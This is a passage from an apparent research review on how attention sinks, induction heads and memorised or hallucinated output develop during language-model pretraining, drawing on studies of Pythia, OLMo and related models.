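Training also produces attention sinks, which can appear at a different time from induction heads. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, compared the two in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model with 64 alternative MLPs in each layer. It uses eight of them for each token, so only about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters are active at a time.

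Xu gave each checkpoint 2,000 artificial sequences of 256 tokens, with a random pair A B inside each sequence and A again at the end. At the final A, Xu measured how much attention each head gave to six targets:

- B, as an induction head would
- the earlier A, as a "duplicate-token" head would
- the token just before the final A
- the first token of the sequence, as in an attention sink
- the final A itself
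- a few other recent tokens

A head's score for a target is its attention to that target divided by a baseline for attention spread evenly over other positions. Xu assigned each head to the class with its highest score if that score was at least 30, but required at least 50 when counting induction heads. In a sequence of 256 tokens, a head can score 30 with only about a tenth of its attention on the target, so some of the "sink" heads may send most of their attention elsewhere.

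No head in the first two layers met the criterion for a sink at any checkpoint of any model. Sinks appeared first in the middle layers and spread outwards. In Pythia, none appeared in the first four layers. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (2026) also found early changes in the middle of the network. In Pythia-1.4B, the heads in one middle layer became different from each other sooner than the heads in an early layer and a late layer did.

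Xu attributes the absence of early-layer sinks to the architecture, but the evidence comes from only three models. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) offer a possible reason in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*. In Llama-3-8B, the first token's vector becomes much longer than those of other tokens from about the second layer on. This changes the direction of the first token's key so that it closely matches other tokens' queries. Heads in the first two layers would come too early to be affected by this change.

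Xu dated each development by the first sampled checkpoint at which it was present, measured in billions of training tokens:

| Development | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least three induction heads | 6 | 23 | 20 |
| Sinks in at least 10% of heads | 6 | 264 | 41 |
| Sinks in at least 50% of heads | 300 | 264 | 419 |
| Share of sinks at the end of training | 57.8% | 80.9% | 75.8% |

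In OLMo, the share of heads that were sinks rose from 7.4 per cent at 117 billion tokens to 70.3 per cent at 264 billion, the next checkpoint in the sample. It rose gradually in the other two models. The two OLMo checkpoints are 147 billion tokens apart, about half of Pythia's whole training run, so the rise between them could have been gradual too, although Xu calls it a sharp transition.

The dates for induction heads are upper limits. OLMoE's earliest public checkpoint, at 20 billion tokens, already had induction heads. Xu's separate check of Pythia included step 1,000, or about 2 billion tokens, where the strongest induction head already scored 125.

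Xu concludes that induction heads and sinks form in two separate transitions in OLMo and OLMoE, with sinks forming after 10 to 20 times as many tokens. The evidence is good for OLMo, where few heads were sinks until long after induction heads had appeared. For OLMoE, the large gap comes from comparing the first few induction heads with the point at which half of all heads are sinks. At the 10 per cent mark, the transitions are much closer, at 20 and 41 billion tokens, and 42 per cent of heads were already sinks by 104 billion.

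The three models also differ in training data, design and length of training, so the comparison does not show which of these caused the different timing. Gu's team trained their own models, with about 60 million parameters, so they could vary the training conditions one at a time. They counted a head as a sink if it gave the first token more than 0.3 of its attention on average. In their standard setup, sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000, or after 1 to 2 billion tokens. A lower learning rate delayed them. Stronger weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero during training, raised the share of heads that were sinks from 18 to 41 per cent, though extreme values removed the sinks and damaged the model.

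When Gu and colleagues used much less training data, the models overfitted and had no sinks. This is the closest link between sinks and memorisation in these experiments, although overfitting is not the same as verbatim copying. The sinks could also have been missing because the data lacked variety, rather than because the models overfitted.

### Why a sink says little about the text

Once a model has sinks, they appear for almost any input. In Llama-3-8B, Gu's team found sinks in 99 per cent of heads on natural text and in 91 per cent on random tokens. The chat version had nearly the same share as the base model. The exception was text made of a single repeated token, which produced no sink because every position then has the same vector as the first.

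Attention sinks seem to form at least partly because a head's weights must add up to 1. When Gu and colleagues trained models of up to 1 billion parameters with sigmoid attention, which lacks this requirement, no sinks formed. A strong sink is to be expected whether a model is reciting a memorised licence or inventing a birth date.

The size of the sink can still depend on how the prompt begins. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) reports that a model trained with a special marker at the start of every text loses its sink, and much of its performance, if the marker is missing, while a model trained without the marker forms a slightly weaker sink on whatever token comes first. Researchers comparing sinks between models therefore have to begin each model's prompts the way its training texts began.

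### Induction heads that take on other jobs

A model's ability to continue repeated sequences persists after induction heads form, but the heads responsible for it change. Xu compared the first set of heads to pass the induction test with the set at the end of training, using their overlap:

overlap = number of heads in both sets / number of heads in either set

The overlap was 0.33 in Pythia and OLMo and 0.29 in OLMoE. In OLMo, it was this low only because new heads joined. In the other two models, some of the strongest early induction heads lost the pattern. The scores of OLMoE's top two fell from 165 and 156 to 3 and 1. Heads that had become sinks, however, remained sinks.

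Xu ablated the former induction heads to test whether they still mattered. In Pythia, three of these heads had turned into sinks. Ablating them at the checkpoint where they first appeared cut accuracy on the repeated sequences by 10.2 percentage points, but ablating them at the end of training had no harmful effect.

One of OLMoE's former induction heads remained important after it switched from attending to B to attending to the earlier A and its induction score fell to 1. Ablating it at the end of training still reduced accuracy by 3.1 points, a large part of the 4 to 5 per cent that the model achieved on this test. Xu interprets finding the earlier A as another step in the same process. The induction score does not reflect this head's contribution because it measures only attention to B.

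### How a model learns not to repeat a name

In the examples so far, the copied token is the right answer. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) studies a task in which copying the more frequent name is wrong. The prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right next word is "Mary", which occurs only once.

Pythia-160M became worse at identifying the right name before it became better. At step 2,000, it ranked the right name higher in only 31.7 per cent of prompts, below the 50 per cent expected by chance, although its loss on ordinary text was still falling. The same dip occurred in all nine further runs the researchers examined, which varied the random seed, data order or starting parameters.

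Choosing "John" is a mistake in using the prompt. The name comes from the sentence, not from a memorised passage, and the training data does not record who received the drink. The task therefore does not measure memorised or ungrounded output as defined here, but it shows in unusual detail how a change in attention can alter an answer.

To study the cause, Dahiya and Blondin compared the two names' logits, the raw scores that softmax turns into probabilities:

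preference = logit(Mary) − logit(John)

They found that the outputs of 21 of the model's 144 heads worsened this preference at step 2,000. Replacing those outputs with averages from prompts without a repeated name improved it by 0.80. In another test, they replaced only the value vectors that the heads read at the first "John" with those from a different name. The heads then promoted the new name. This is good evidence that the heads copy a name's identity rather than simply favouring "John".

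What the early model lacked was a way to suppress the repeated name. The researchers took the finished model and looked for the head whose output did most to favour the right answer. They then traced this head, known as L8H9, back through training. As the model was about to produce the missing name, L8H9 behaved as follows:

| Checkpoint | Attention to the second "John" | Direct effect on John's logit |
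|---|---|---|
| Step 2,000 | 0.0088 | −0.03 |
| Step 3,000 | 0.849 | −1.34 |
| End of training | 0.934 | −6.22 |

In a thousand steps, the head went from placing almost no attention on the second "John" to placing most of it there, and its output began to lower that name's probability. The model began to recover over the same interval.

Dahiya and Blondin then copied the head's final parameters into the model from step 2,000 and changed nothing else. The average preference rose from −0.753 to +0.849, and the model chose the right name in 68.7 per cent of prompts. This closed about 35 per cent of the gap to the finished model. The same experiment closed 68 per cent of the gap in the 410-million-parameter model and 41 per cent in the 1-billion-parameter one.

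The transplant is causal evidence that changes to a single head can reverse a wrong answer. But it replaced the head's value and output parameters as well as its queries and keys, so it does not separate the effect of where the head attends from the effect of what it does with the information. Heads other than L8H9 are also involved. The finished model still chose correctly in 78 per cent of prompts when the researchers replaced L8H9's output.

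The effect of attention to a given word can also change during training. When the researchers replaced the model's internal state at the second "John" with random noise, the preference for Mary rose by 0.92 at step 2,000 but fell by 4.13 at the end of training. Information at that position led the model to repeat the name early on, but later the model relied on it to avoid repeating the name. A large attention weight on a repeated name could therefore accompany a right answer at one checkpoint and a wrong one at another. Related reversals appeared in two GPT-2 models and in OLMo-1B, though the mechanism may differ.

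### Changing heads behind factual answers

The answer to the name task is in the prompt, but naming a capital city requires information from training. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) tested OLMo-7B on 160 facts of this kind with prompts such as "Canada has the capital city of". They used 40 checkpoints between 20 and 838 billion training tokens, plus the final model at about 2.7 trillion.

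The model learned facts about places sooner than facts about people. It reached 80 per cent accuracy on the first token of the answer after 104 billion training tokens when the answer was a location, and after 293 billion when it was a person's name. The team suggests this is because the training data contains many more prominent people than places, which makes the right person harder to pick out.

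The team traced each prediction backwards through the network to find which heads contributed to it, keeping only components that contributed more than a set threshold. It then classified the heads by how broadly they contributed. "General" heads contributed across the whole sentence. "Answer-specific" heads contributed to the answers of particular facts, but not broadly enough to fit another class.

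The number of active heads rose from 113 to 423 out of 1,024. General heads increased from 94 to 233 and answer-specific heads from 11 to 99. General heads were the most stable, with a 95 per cent chance of keeping their role from one checkpoint to the next. Answer-specific heads had a 48 per cent chance of keeping their role and a 29 per cent chance of becoming inactive.

The overlap between the answer-specific heads at 838 billion tokens and those in the final model was 0.2. Two sets of 99 heads with that overlap would share 33. Hakimi and colleagues describe this as high turnover even between the last two checkpoints, but those checkpoints are almost 1.9 trillion tokens apart, more than twice the 838 billion that came before. The turnover between closely spaced checkpoints is better evidence that these roles are unstable. Some of it may be noise, though, since a head can count as answer-specific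 because of a single fact, and a small change can move it across the threshold.

The MLPs looked more stable than the heads, which would fit the view that MLPs store the facts. But the researchers warn that two of their choices could make MLPs look more general and more stable than they are. They used a threshold of 0.9 for MLPs and 0.1 for heads, and they treated each layer's MLP as one unit even though it contains thousands of neurons.

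This experiment tested correct factual answers but did not separate recalled facts from memorised sentences. For example, "Canada has the capital city of Ottawa" might occur word for word in the training data. It also measured what heads contributed, not their attention weights. If the set of contributing heads keeps changing while accuracy stays high, an attention pattern that indicates a recalled fact at one checkpoint may not do so at another.

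### Abilities that a model gains and loses

Some abilities disappear along with the mechanisms behind them. Li and Sreedhar, in *What a Small Autoregressive Transformer Briefly Learns and Then Forgets*, trained an 11.5-million-parameter model on text resembling TinyStories, using five random seeds. Most tests of word associations showed stable learning. On three of eight tests of sentence structure, however, the model reached a peak between steps 180 and 2,130 and then declined, in every run:

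| Ability tested | Accuracy at the peak | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ending a sentence | 74% | 24% |
| Continuing after a modal verb, such as "can" | 87% | 66% |
| Putting adjectives in order | 89% | 64% |

Li and Sreedhar patched internal states between the peak and final checkpoints of two more runs to locate the cause of the first decline. The largest effects were in the first three layers, at 38.3 percentage points in one run and 23.3 in the other, although the second result was not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. A different attention head in the first layer was especially important in each run.

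In some cases, ablating one of these heads helped on one test and hurt on another, which suggests that training had given the head a different use rather than disabling it. Li and Sreedhar describe the decline as a growing gap between memorisation and generalisation. But the tests measure sentence structure, so they do not show that the model was reproducing more of its training text.

A model might stop using a general rule because memorising its training examples gives a lower loss. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) reviews this explanation for similar short-lived solutions in artificial tasks. Researchers could test it here by measuring whether verbatim copying increases as the model's ability to end a sentence declines.

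### What a series of checkpoints can miss

Checkpoints show a model only at separate moments, so how it changed between them is unknown. L8H9 may have shifted its attention to the second "John" within 50 steps or over the full 1,000 between checkpoints. This uncertainty is greatest at the start of training, when attention changes fastest. The earliest public checkpoint of OLMo 1B comes after 2 billion tokens, and by that point in Pythia's training, attention had already moved away from its average pattern.

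Most large models are also trained only once. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) compares six copies of a 51-million-parameter model trained with different random seeds. All six learned to repeat a code word from earlier in the text, but each used different heads. In one copy, ablating four heads cut accuracy from about 96 to 20 per cent, while ablating four random heads in the same layer did no harm. A finding about a particular head may therefore hold for only one training run, even if the behaviour appears in every run.

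Choosing which heads to track can also distort the history. Dahiya and Blondin chose L8H9 because it mattered at the end of training. Tracing it back through earlier checkpoints shows when it took on its final role, but not whether other heads had filled that role before and then stopped. Tracking only the induction heads of the finished OLMoE would likewise have missed its two strongest early induction heads. Testing every head at each checkpoint, as Xu did, avoids this problem, provided the test covers all the ways a head can contribute.

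To connect these changes to memorised or ungrounded output, researchers would need to label what the model wrote at each checkpoint as well as recording its attention. Pythia's public data order makes this possible for memorised text. A researcher could take passages the model trained on just before and just after the induction window, run the extraction test on each, and check whether the model's ability to recite them changes when its attention does.

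## When memorised text and false answers appear during pretraining

Pythia's public checkpoints and data let researchers see when memorised output appears during training, as well as when attention patterns form. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) followed memorised passages through the training of six Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They tracked losses and gradients but not attention weights, so their evidence about attention is limited to the parameters that produce it.

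### How one training step changes the loss on a passage

A training step subtracts an update from the parameters. Each passage in the batch contributes a part of that update. Momentum, which carries over earlier gradients, contributes another part, and so does weight decay. Eichin's team calculates how each part p changes the loss on a chosen passage x:

effect of p = −‖Φ(x)‖ × ‖u_p‖ × cos(Φ(x), u_p)

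Here u_p is the part of the update that comes from p. Φ(x) is the gradient of the loss on x, which lists how steeply that loss rises with each parameter, averaged along the path from the old parameters to the new ones. The formula has three factors:

- Sensitivity, ‖Φ(x)‖, is how strongly the loss on x reacts to any change in the parameters.
- Update size, ‖u_p‖, is how far p moves the parameters.
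- Alignment, the cosine, is how well the direction of that movement suits x. It lies between −1 and 1. A positive value lowers the loss on x, and a negative value raises it.

If the sensitivity is 2 and the update size is 0.01, an alignment of 0.35 changes the loss by −0.007, and an alignment of −0.05 changes it by +0.001. The total change is the sum of the effects of all the parts. The team can also break each effect down by layer.

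The formula is exact for a real update, but Pythia's checkpoints do not include the optimiser's internal state. The team therefore left out momentum and estimated the typical size of recent gradients from 256 other sequences. Leaving out momentum matters because, with Pythia's settings, the current batch contributes only a tenth of the running average that sets the direction of a step. The team also simulated the passages' occurrences by adding the passages, at each checkpoint, to a batch from the end of the training data and computing a single update. The results show what training on a passage would have done at that checkpoint, whether or not the passage occurred there.

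### Four groups of passages

For each model, the team sampled 32 passages for each of four groups. It sorted them by whether the final model could complete them in the 32-extractable test and by how often the 32-token continuation occurs in the training corpus:

| Copies in the corpus | Extractable | Not extractable |
|---|---|---|
| Up to five | Recollected | Control |
| More than five | Recited | Duplicated control |

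The sample leaves out computer code and text with repeated substrings, so most passages resemble ordinary English. The team failed to reproduce between 10 and 20 per cent of the completions that earlier researchers had recorded, probably because small numerical differences between computers can change a token, and one changed token is enough to fail the test.

In the 1-billion-parameter model, the average loss on recited passages had diverged from the loss on controls by step 256, and the average loss on recollected passages had diverged by step 1,000. By step 10,000, the model's most probable token was correct more than 80 per cent of the time in the memorised passages, almost twice as often as in the controls. Eichin and colleagues conclude that much memorisation happens very early.

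That conclusion needs a qualification for recollected passages. Pythia trains on about 2.1 million tokens per step, so by step 1,000 it had used about 1 per cent of the 207-billion-token deduplicated corpus. If copies are spread evenly, a passage with one copy had about a 1 per cent chance of appearing by then, and one with five copies had about a 5 per cent chance. The model had therefore probably not trained on most of the recollected passages when their loss separated from that of the controls. These passages may be easier to predict, or the corpus may contain near-copies that an exact count misses. Nguyen and colleagues avoided this problem by using random bits.

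Repetition in the corpus is a more plausible cause of recited passages. A passage would need roughly 400 copies in the corpus to be expected to appear once in training by step 256, and some boilerplate is that common.

### Why repeated passages need repetition

Sensitivity and update size changed similarly during training in all four groups, but alignment differed. The team measured "self alignment", the alignment between a passage and the update it causes. Self alignment is below 1 because the optimiser changes the gradient's direction when it rescales each entry by the size of recent gradients. Through most of training, it was 0.3 to 0.4 for recited passages, about 0.25 for recollected ones and about 0.18 for the controls. Recited passages therefore moved the parameters in directions that suited them better.

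Training on other text also interfered more with recited passages. From step 256 onwards, updates from the rest of the data were negatively aligned with these passages, so they raised the loss on them. For recollected passages and controls, this alignment stayed near zero. Eichin's team infers that a model has to see recited passages repeatedly because other updates keep overwriting them, and that recollected passages depend on directions in parameter space that other updates rarely disturb. Weight decay had a similar effect, and both kinds of forgetting were weaker in larger models.

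This explanation fits the data, but the team grouped the passages by outcome. A rare passage that other training had overwritten would have failed the extraction test and been left out of the recollected group. The rate of interference in that group may therefore be low partly because the group includes only rare passages that survived.

### Predicting which passages a model will memorise

Biderman and colleagues had found that a model's intermediate checkpoints are better than smaller, fully trained models at predicting what it will finally memorise. Eichin's team tested how early in training such predictions work. They trained a linear classifier on the 128 passages of the 1-billion-parameter model, half of them memorised, using measurements from one checkpoint at a time. In each of six rounds, they held back a sixth of the passages for testing.

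| Measurements used | Accuracy at step 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Loss alone | 84.4% |
| Sensitivity, update size and alignments | 75.0% |
| Both together | 90.6% |

At step 256, every version was correct for 67 to 69 per cent of passages. The combined classifier's accuracy peaked at 96.1 per cent by step 40,000. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the combined classifier reached 88.3 per cent accuracy at step 10,000, compared with 77.3 per cent for the loss alone. Larger models predict ordinary text better, so a low loss is weaker evidence that a passage was memorised.

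With 128 passages, the increase from 84.4 to 90.6 per cent is only eight more correct classifications. The controls also came from the end of the training data, which only the last checkpoint had been trained on, while the memorised passages could come from anywhere in the data. Some of the accuracy may therefore come from distinguishing text the model had already been trained on from text it had not. Controls matched for their position in the training order would show whether this is the case.

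The classifier used no attention weights. It separates memorised from non-memorised training text, and the sample includes no false answers. An invented birth date might also have a low loss. A claim that never occurred in training has no real occurrence from which to compute self alignment, although one could be simulated in the same way.

### Lower layers, MLPs and attention projections

The memorised passages were most sensitive to changes in the lower layers, where their self alignment was also highest. Among layer types, their self alignment was highest in the MLPs, at about twice that of the controls. It was also much higher than that of the controls in the query, key and value matrices. Other training data and weight decay damaged recited passages mainly in the first four layers.

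The team tested whether these measurements identify parameters that the model needs for recitation. They ranked individual parameters by how much each had helped to reduce the loss on the 64 memorised passages, then set the top ones to zero in the final model. The input embeddings came first in a ranking of all parameters, but zeroing them damaged the controls as much as the memorised passages, so the team excluded them.

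With measurements up to step 2,000, bringing the number of extractable passages close to zero required zeroing about one parameter in 5,000. With measurements from later in training, zeroing one in 50,000 was enough. The smaller ablations raised the loss on the controls by less than 0.1. Similar ablations worked in the other models tested, which had up to 2.8 billion parameters.

Most of the ablated parameters were in attention layers, although self alignment was strongest in the MLPs. Both can be true if the MLPs' contribution is spread across many parameters and the attention layers' contribution is concentrated in fewer. The team chose and tested the parameters on the same 64 passages, so the ablation does not show whether these parameters also support other memorised text.

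### One head in the first layer

Eichin's team then ablated heads one at a time in the three attention layers where the memorised passages' updates aligned most with one another. In the 1-billion-parameter model, most heads made little difference when ablated, but ablating head 0 in the first layer left only 5 recited passages and 1 recollected passage extractable. The team reports that a single head has this effect in models up to that size, but found no such head in models with 1.4 billion parameters or more. The team compares the head with a memorisation head that Stoehr and colleagues found in a small GPT-Neo model.

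The ablation also raised the loss on the controls by about 0.25, so the typical probability of the correct token fell to about 78 per cent of its former value. This is a moderate drop for ordinary prediction, but an exact match requires 32 correct tokens in a row, so general damage could break many matches. A useful comparison would be text that a model can continue without having memorised it, such as a long number sequence, but the sample excluded such text. If the ablation broke those continuations too, the head would be needed for long exact output in general.

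The head is in Pythia's first layer, where it reads token embeddings before any MLP has changed them, so its attention can depend only on which tokens are present and where they are. It might combine neighbouring tokens into something that later layers recognise, but its attention cannot depend on the model having already recognised a memorised passage. Nguyen's small models worked this way, with attention identifying the sequence and the MLP storing it. Eichin's team did not test this explanation or examine the head's attention weights, and the ablation removed the head's values along with its attention pattern.

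### Memorised text and attention heads on one timeline

To compare these dates with those of induction heads, it helps to know when the heads should form. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small models with different batch sizes and context lengths and found a simple rule for the step at which induction scores begin to rise:

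U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

B is the number of sequences per step and C is their length in tokens. For Pythia, with 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step, the rule gives about step 390, or 0.8 billion tokens. Predicted and observed points in training, measured in tokens, had a correlation of 0.986 across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. Model size made no significant difference.

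Direct measurements fit this. Xu found a strong induction head in the 1-billion-parameter model at step 1,000, and Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, found that induction heads appear around the same step in seven Pythia models. They also tracked function-vector heads, which pass on a compact representation of the task demonstrated by examples in the prompt. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* also reports when name-mover heads, which copy a name from earlier in the prompt, appear.

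| Pythia step | Tokens | Development | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.5 billion | Loss on recited passages separates from controls (1B model) | Eichin and colleagues |
| About 390 | 0.8 billion | Induction scores should begin to rise | Calculated from Aoyama and colleagues |
| 1,000 | 2.1 billion | Strong induction head present (1B model) | Xu |
| 1,000 | 2.1 billion | Loss on recollected passages separates (1B model) | Eichin and colleagues |
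| 1,000–4,000 | 2–8 billion | Name-mover heads form | *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) |
| 10,000 | 21 billion | Over 80% of tokens correct in memorised passages (1B model) | Eichin and colleagues |
| About 16,000 | 34 billion | Function-vector heads form | Yin and Steinhardt |
| 40,000 | 84 billion | Prediction of memorised passages peaks (1B model) | Eichin and colleagues |

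The first signs of memorisation appear and induction heads form within the first 2 billion tokens. The gap for recited passages seems to open slightly before the heads form, so it probably doesn't depend on fully formed induction heads. The public checkpoints are too far apart to establish the order with confidence, and the estimate of when function-vector heads form comes from only eight checkpoints.

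Other things also change in this period. For example, Pythia's accuracy on BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers a grammatical sentence to a slightly altered ungrammatical one, levels off at around step 10,000. Shared timing is therefore weak evidence that induction heads enable memorisation. Under Aoyama's rule, shortening the context should delay the heads, so a stronger test would be to shorten it and check whether memorisation is delayed too. Shorter contexts also affect other parts of training, so the experiment would need controls.

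### Forgetting and recency

Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization Without Overfitting*, found that larger models needed fewer passes through their training data to predict 90 per cent of its tokens correctly. Larger models also forgot less, and the share they retained levelled off at a higher baseline. Eichin's results support the finding about forgetting but contradict the one about speed. However, Tirumala's team counted every correctly predicted training token as memorised, including tokens that a better language model could guess, whereas Eichin's team followed passages that each final model could recite.

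Leybzon and Kervadec found in *Learning, Forgetting, Remembering* that the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model memorised text at the highest rates early in training and at the very end, and at the lowest rates midway. Examples from early in training were more likely to stay memorised, while the model repeatedly forgot and relearned others.

The high rate at the end is consistent with evidence from OLMo-2 13B. *Studying Memorization Dynamics in Large Language Models Across Pre-Training* compares the main phase of training with the cooldown, a short final phase in which developers lower the learning rate. Text from the cooldown was significantly easier to extract than earlier text, even though the model had trained on it fewer times. The paper attributes this to recency and forgetting. But developers often choose different data for a cooldown, so the type of text may also contribute.

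The same paper reports results for merged models, which developers make by averaging the parameters of several models. Their losses suggested less overfitting, yet training text was often easier to extract from them than from any of the original models. Loss alone may therefore be an unreliable guide to when a model memorised a text.

Testing only the final model can also miss forgetting that happened during training. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) followed the trace of a single copy of a document in OLMo 2 by comparing a model that had trained on the copy with one that had not. After the copy, both models trained on identical data. Across the checkpoints, each trace rose to a peak and then faded. By the end of training, 21 per cent of the peak survived for early copies and up to 82 per cent for late ones. Early copies were still almost as detectable as late ones because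 their peaks had been larger. For example, 21 per cent of a peak of 0.10 and 82 per cent of a peak of 0.026 both leave about 0.021.

This experiment measured whether a document leaves a detectable trace, which requires much less memorisation than reciting it. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) found that models also forget facts. After researchers inserted new facts into OLMo's training, its knowledge of them faded along a power law, quickly at first and then more slowly.

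When a model memorises text may depend on patterns in the data as well as on recency. In *For Better or for Worse, Transformers Seek Patterns for Memorization*, Panwar, Weiss and colleagues (2025) trained models repeatedly on mixtures of datasets. The models memorised the datasets in separate bursts and in a consistent order, which the researchers attribute to patterns that make some datasets easier to learn. When the data had few or no patterns, larger models sometimes memorised it later than smaller ones. A sudden rise in memorised output can therefore come from the composition of the data and need not mean that attention has changed.

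### Memories that disappear and return

A model may fail to recite a passage at one checkpoint and then recite it at a later one, without further training on that passage. *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models* (Duan, Khona and colleagues, 2025) studied complex passages that occurred only once in the training data. The study followed Pythia-1B from step 10,000 to step 43,000 (about 21 to 90 billion tokens) and repeated the analysis with another open model, Amber-7B.

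In one study, researchers gave the model 32 tokens and counted the edits needed to turn its continuation into the next 64 tokens of the original. One inserted word adds only one edit. For individual passages, this distance rose and fell between checkpoints, but the average showed no clear trend. Passages were memorised about as often as they were forgotten.

The team then took passages that needed more than 50 edits at step 10,000 but fewer than 10 at some point in the next 10,000 steps. It added a little random noise to every parameter of the step-10,000 model, repeated this 200 times and kept the best continuation for each passage. The noise recovered many of these passages, whereas sampling 200 continuations from the unaltered model at each of four temperatures did not recover them reliably. The noise did not recover passages that had never appeared memorised or that the model had not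 yet reached in training. Duan and colleagues call this effect latent memorisation and found that latently memorised passages have a much lower loss than passages the model has not memorised.

The comparison with unseen passages makes it unlikely that 200 attempts produced the matches by luck. But some of the matched passages may have near-copies elsewhere in the training text. One published example is an automatic reply from an Ubuntu help channel, and another is a website disclaimer. Both kinds of text recur with small changes. The team repeated its analysis without passages that shared 30 or more consecutive tokens with other training text, but templates with frequent small changes could pass that filter.

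Latent memorisation is a further reason why passages that fail the extraction test make an unreliable comparison group for research on attention.

### Repeated data and induction heads

*Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022) linked memorisation directly to damage in attention heads. The researchers trained models on data that included a repeated portion. Performance on new text was much worse when that portion was repeated an intermediate number of times, but repeating it a few times or very many times did little harm. The harm peaked at about the point where the loss on the repeated data approached zero, which suggests that the models were memorising it. Their ability to copy from the prompt suffered disproportionately, and their induction heads deteriorated with it.

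A plausible reason is that a model has less need to copy from earlier text when it has memorised what comes next. If its parameters already predict the next word, an induction head improves the prediction very little, so training would do less to maintain one. The experiment altered the data and measured both effects, so it shows that repetition can damage induction heads, but not that worse induction heads make a model recite more.

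Aoyama and colleagues later varied the share of training sequences in which a pair of tokens occurred more than once. More repetition produced stronger induction heads, and with the least repetition none formed. This is compatible with the seemingly opposite result of the 2022 experiment, because the two experiments varied different kinds of repetition. Aoyama and colleagues varied repetition within a single context, where attending to the earlier pair helps to predict the later one. The 2022 experiment repeated text across training steps, where no head can attend to the earlier copy. Aoyama's experiment therefore does not test the earlier result. Any study of memorisation and attention needs to measure separately how much a text repeats itself and how often it recurs in the corpus.

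### Hallucination scores that oscillate

There is no comparable timeline for ungrounded output. The closest evidence is from *Hallucination Detox* (Mohammadzadeh, Guerra and colleagues, 2024), which tested 16 Pythia models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, at 20 evenly spaced checkpoints. The models' scores went up and down throughout training, even as the training loss settled. In question answering, the best results came before the final checkpoint. Larger models were hardly more consistent than smaller ones, and beyond a certain size they did not hallucinate much less.

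The team used four main measures, none of which checks whether the training data supports a claim:

| Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT | Whether several answers from the same model contradict each other |
| HaluEval | Whether an answer matches a reference answer |
| XSum with Rouge-1 | How many words a summary shares with a reference summary |
| Perplexity | How probable the model finds a text |

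A model that always gives the same invented birth date would score well on SelfCheckGPT, and one that repeats a myth from its training data would score badly on HaluEval. Some of the change in scores between checkpoints could be sampling noise, which repeated tests at the same checkpoint would reveal.

The team's proposed remedy, Sensitivity Dropout, has the same limitation. It switches off the entries in the second-to-last layer's vectors that vary most between checkpoints, to lower a score that rises when a model's repeated answers differ in meaning. When the team used it to continue training Llama 3.1 8B on Wikipedia text, answers became more consistent, but FactScore, a measure of factual accuracy, rose only from 0.39 to 0.44, and the share of exact matches on HaluEval stayed at 0.75.

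To avoid searching the corpus, a researcher could instead ask each checkpoint about invented people, as Zucchet's team did with its small model. The checkpoints would also have to be closer together early in training. Twenty evenly spaced Pythia checkpoints are about 7,000 steps (15 billion tokens) apart, so induction heads and the first signs of memorisation both appear within the first interval.

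## Attention weights on memorised passages in trained models

A finished model allows a simpler comparison than a series of checkpoints. Researchers can run it on passages it reproduces and passages it doesn't, then check whether the attention weights differ. Choosing the passages is the hard part, because text can pass an extraction test for several reasons.

### Sorting memorised passages by origin

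In *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, Prashanth and colleagues sort training passages by asking up to three questions in order:

1. Can the model complete the passage in the 32-extractable test? If not, the passage is non-memorised.
2. Does the passage have more than five copies in the training data? If so, the model recites it.
3. Does it follow a template that repeats or counts upwards? If so, the model reconstructs it. If not, the model recollects it.

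The order matters because a run of consecutive numbers with six copies counts as recited, even though a model could continue it without having memorised it.

These groups depend only on the text and the corpus. Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, tested whether the groups also differ in their attention weights. They split 64-token passages from the Pile into a 32-token prompt and a 32-token continuation. For each passage, every attention head produces a 64 by 64 grid in which row i shows how position i distributes its attention.

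Viewed as a picture, the grid shows a vertical bar where many later tokens attend to the same line break. A repeated sequence appears as a diagonal line, because each token attends to its earlier copy, a fixed distance back. If the sequence moves, the line moves too but keeps its shape. Convolutional neural networks (CNNs), a standard design for image recognition, can detect such shapes wherever they occur, so the team trained CNNs to sort the grids into classes.

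The team merged the grids of all the heads in each layer by taking either the highest or the average weight at each point, and gave the CNN one grid per layer. It used 4,000 passages per class for training and 2,000 for testing. With eight CNN configurations, three Pythia models (2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters) and three stages of CNN training, this produced 144,000 test predictions per class. The team kept the training short so that a taxonomy would do well only if its classes were easy to see in the attention weights.

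### Scoring 54 taxonomies

The team compared 54 ways of dividing the passages, using the F1 score. F1 combines precision P, the share of passages assigned to a class that belong there, with recall R, the share of the class that the classifier finds. (This statistical "recall" has nothing to do with memory.)

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The CNNs labelled 153,012 grids as recollected, and 96,014 of those labels were right, so precision was 0.627. There were 144,000 recollected grids in all, so recall was 0.667 and the F1 score was 0.647. Dentan's team ranked each taxonomy by the F1 score of its worst class.

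| Classes besides non-memorised | Lowest F1 |
|---|---|
| Guessed; all others | 89.0% |
| Repeating or counting template; all others | 87.7% |
| More than 5 copies; all others | 80.8% |
| More than 1,000 copies; all others | 69.4% |
| At most 50 copies; code; all others | 72.8% |
| Recited; reconstructed; recollected | 64.7% |

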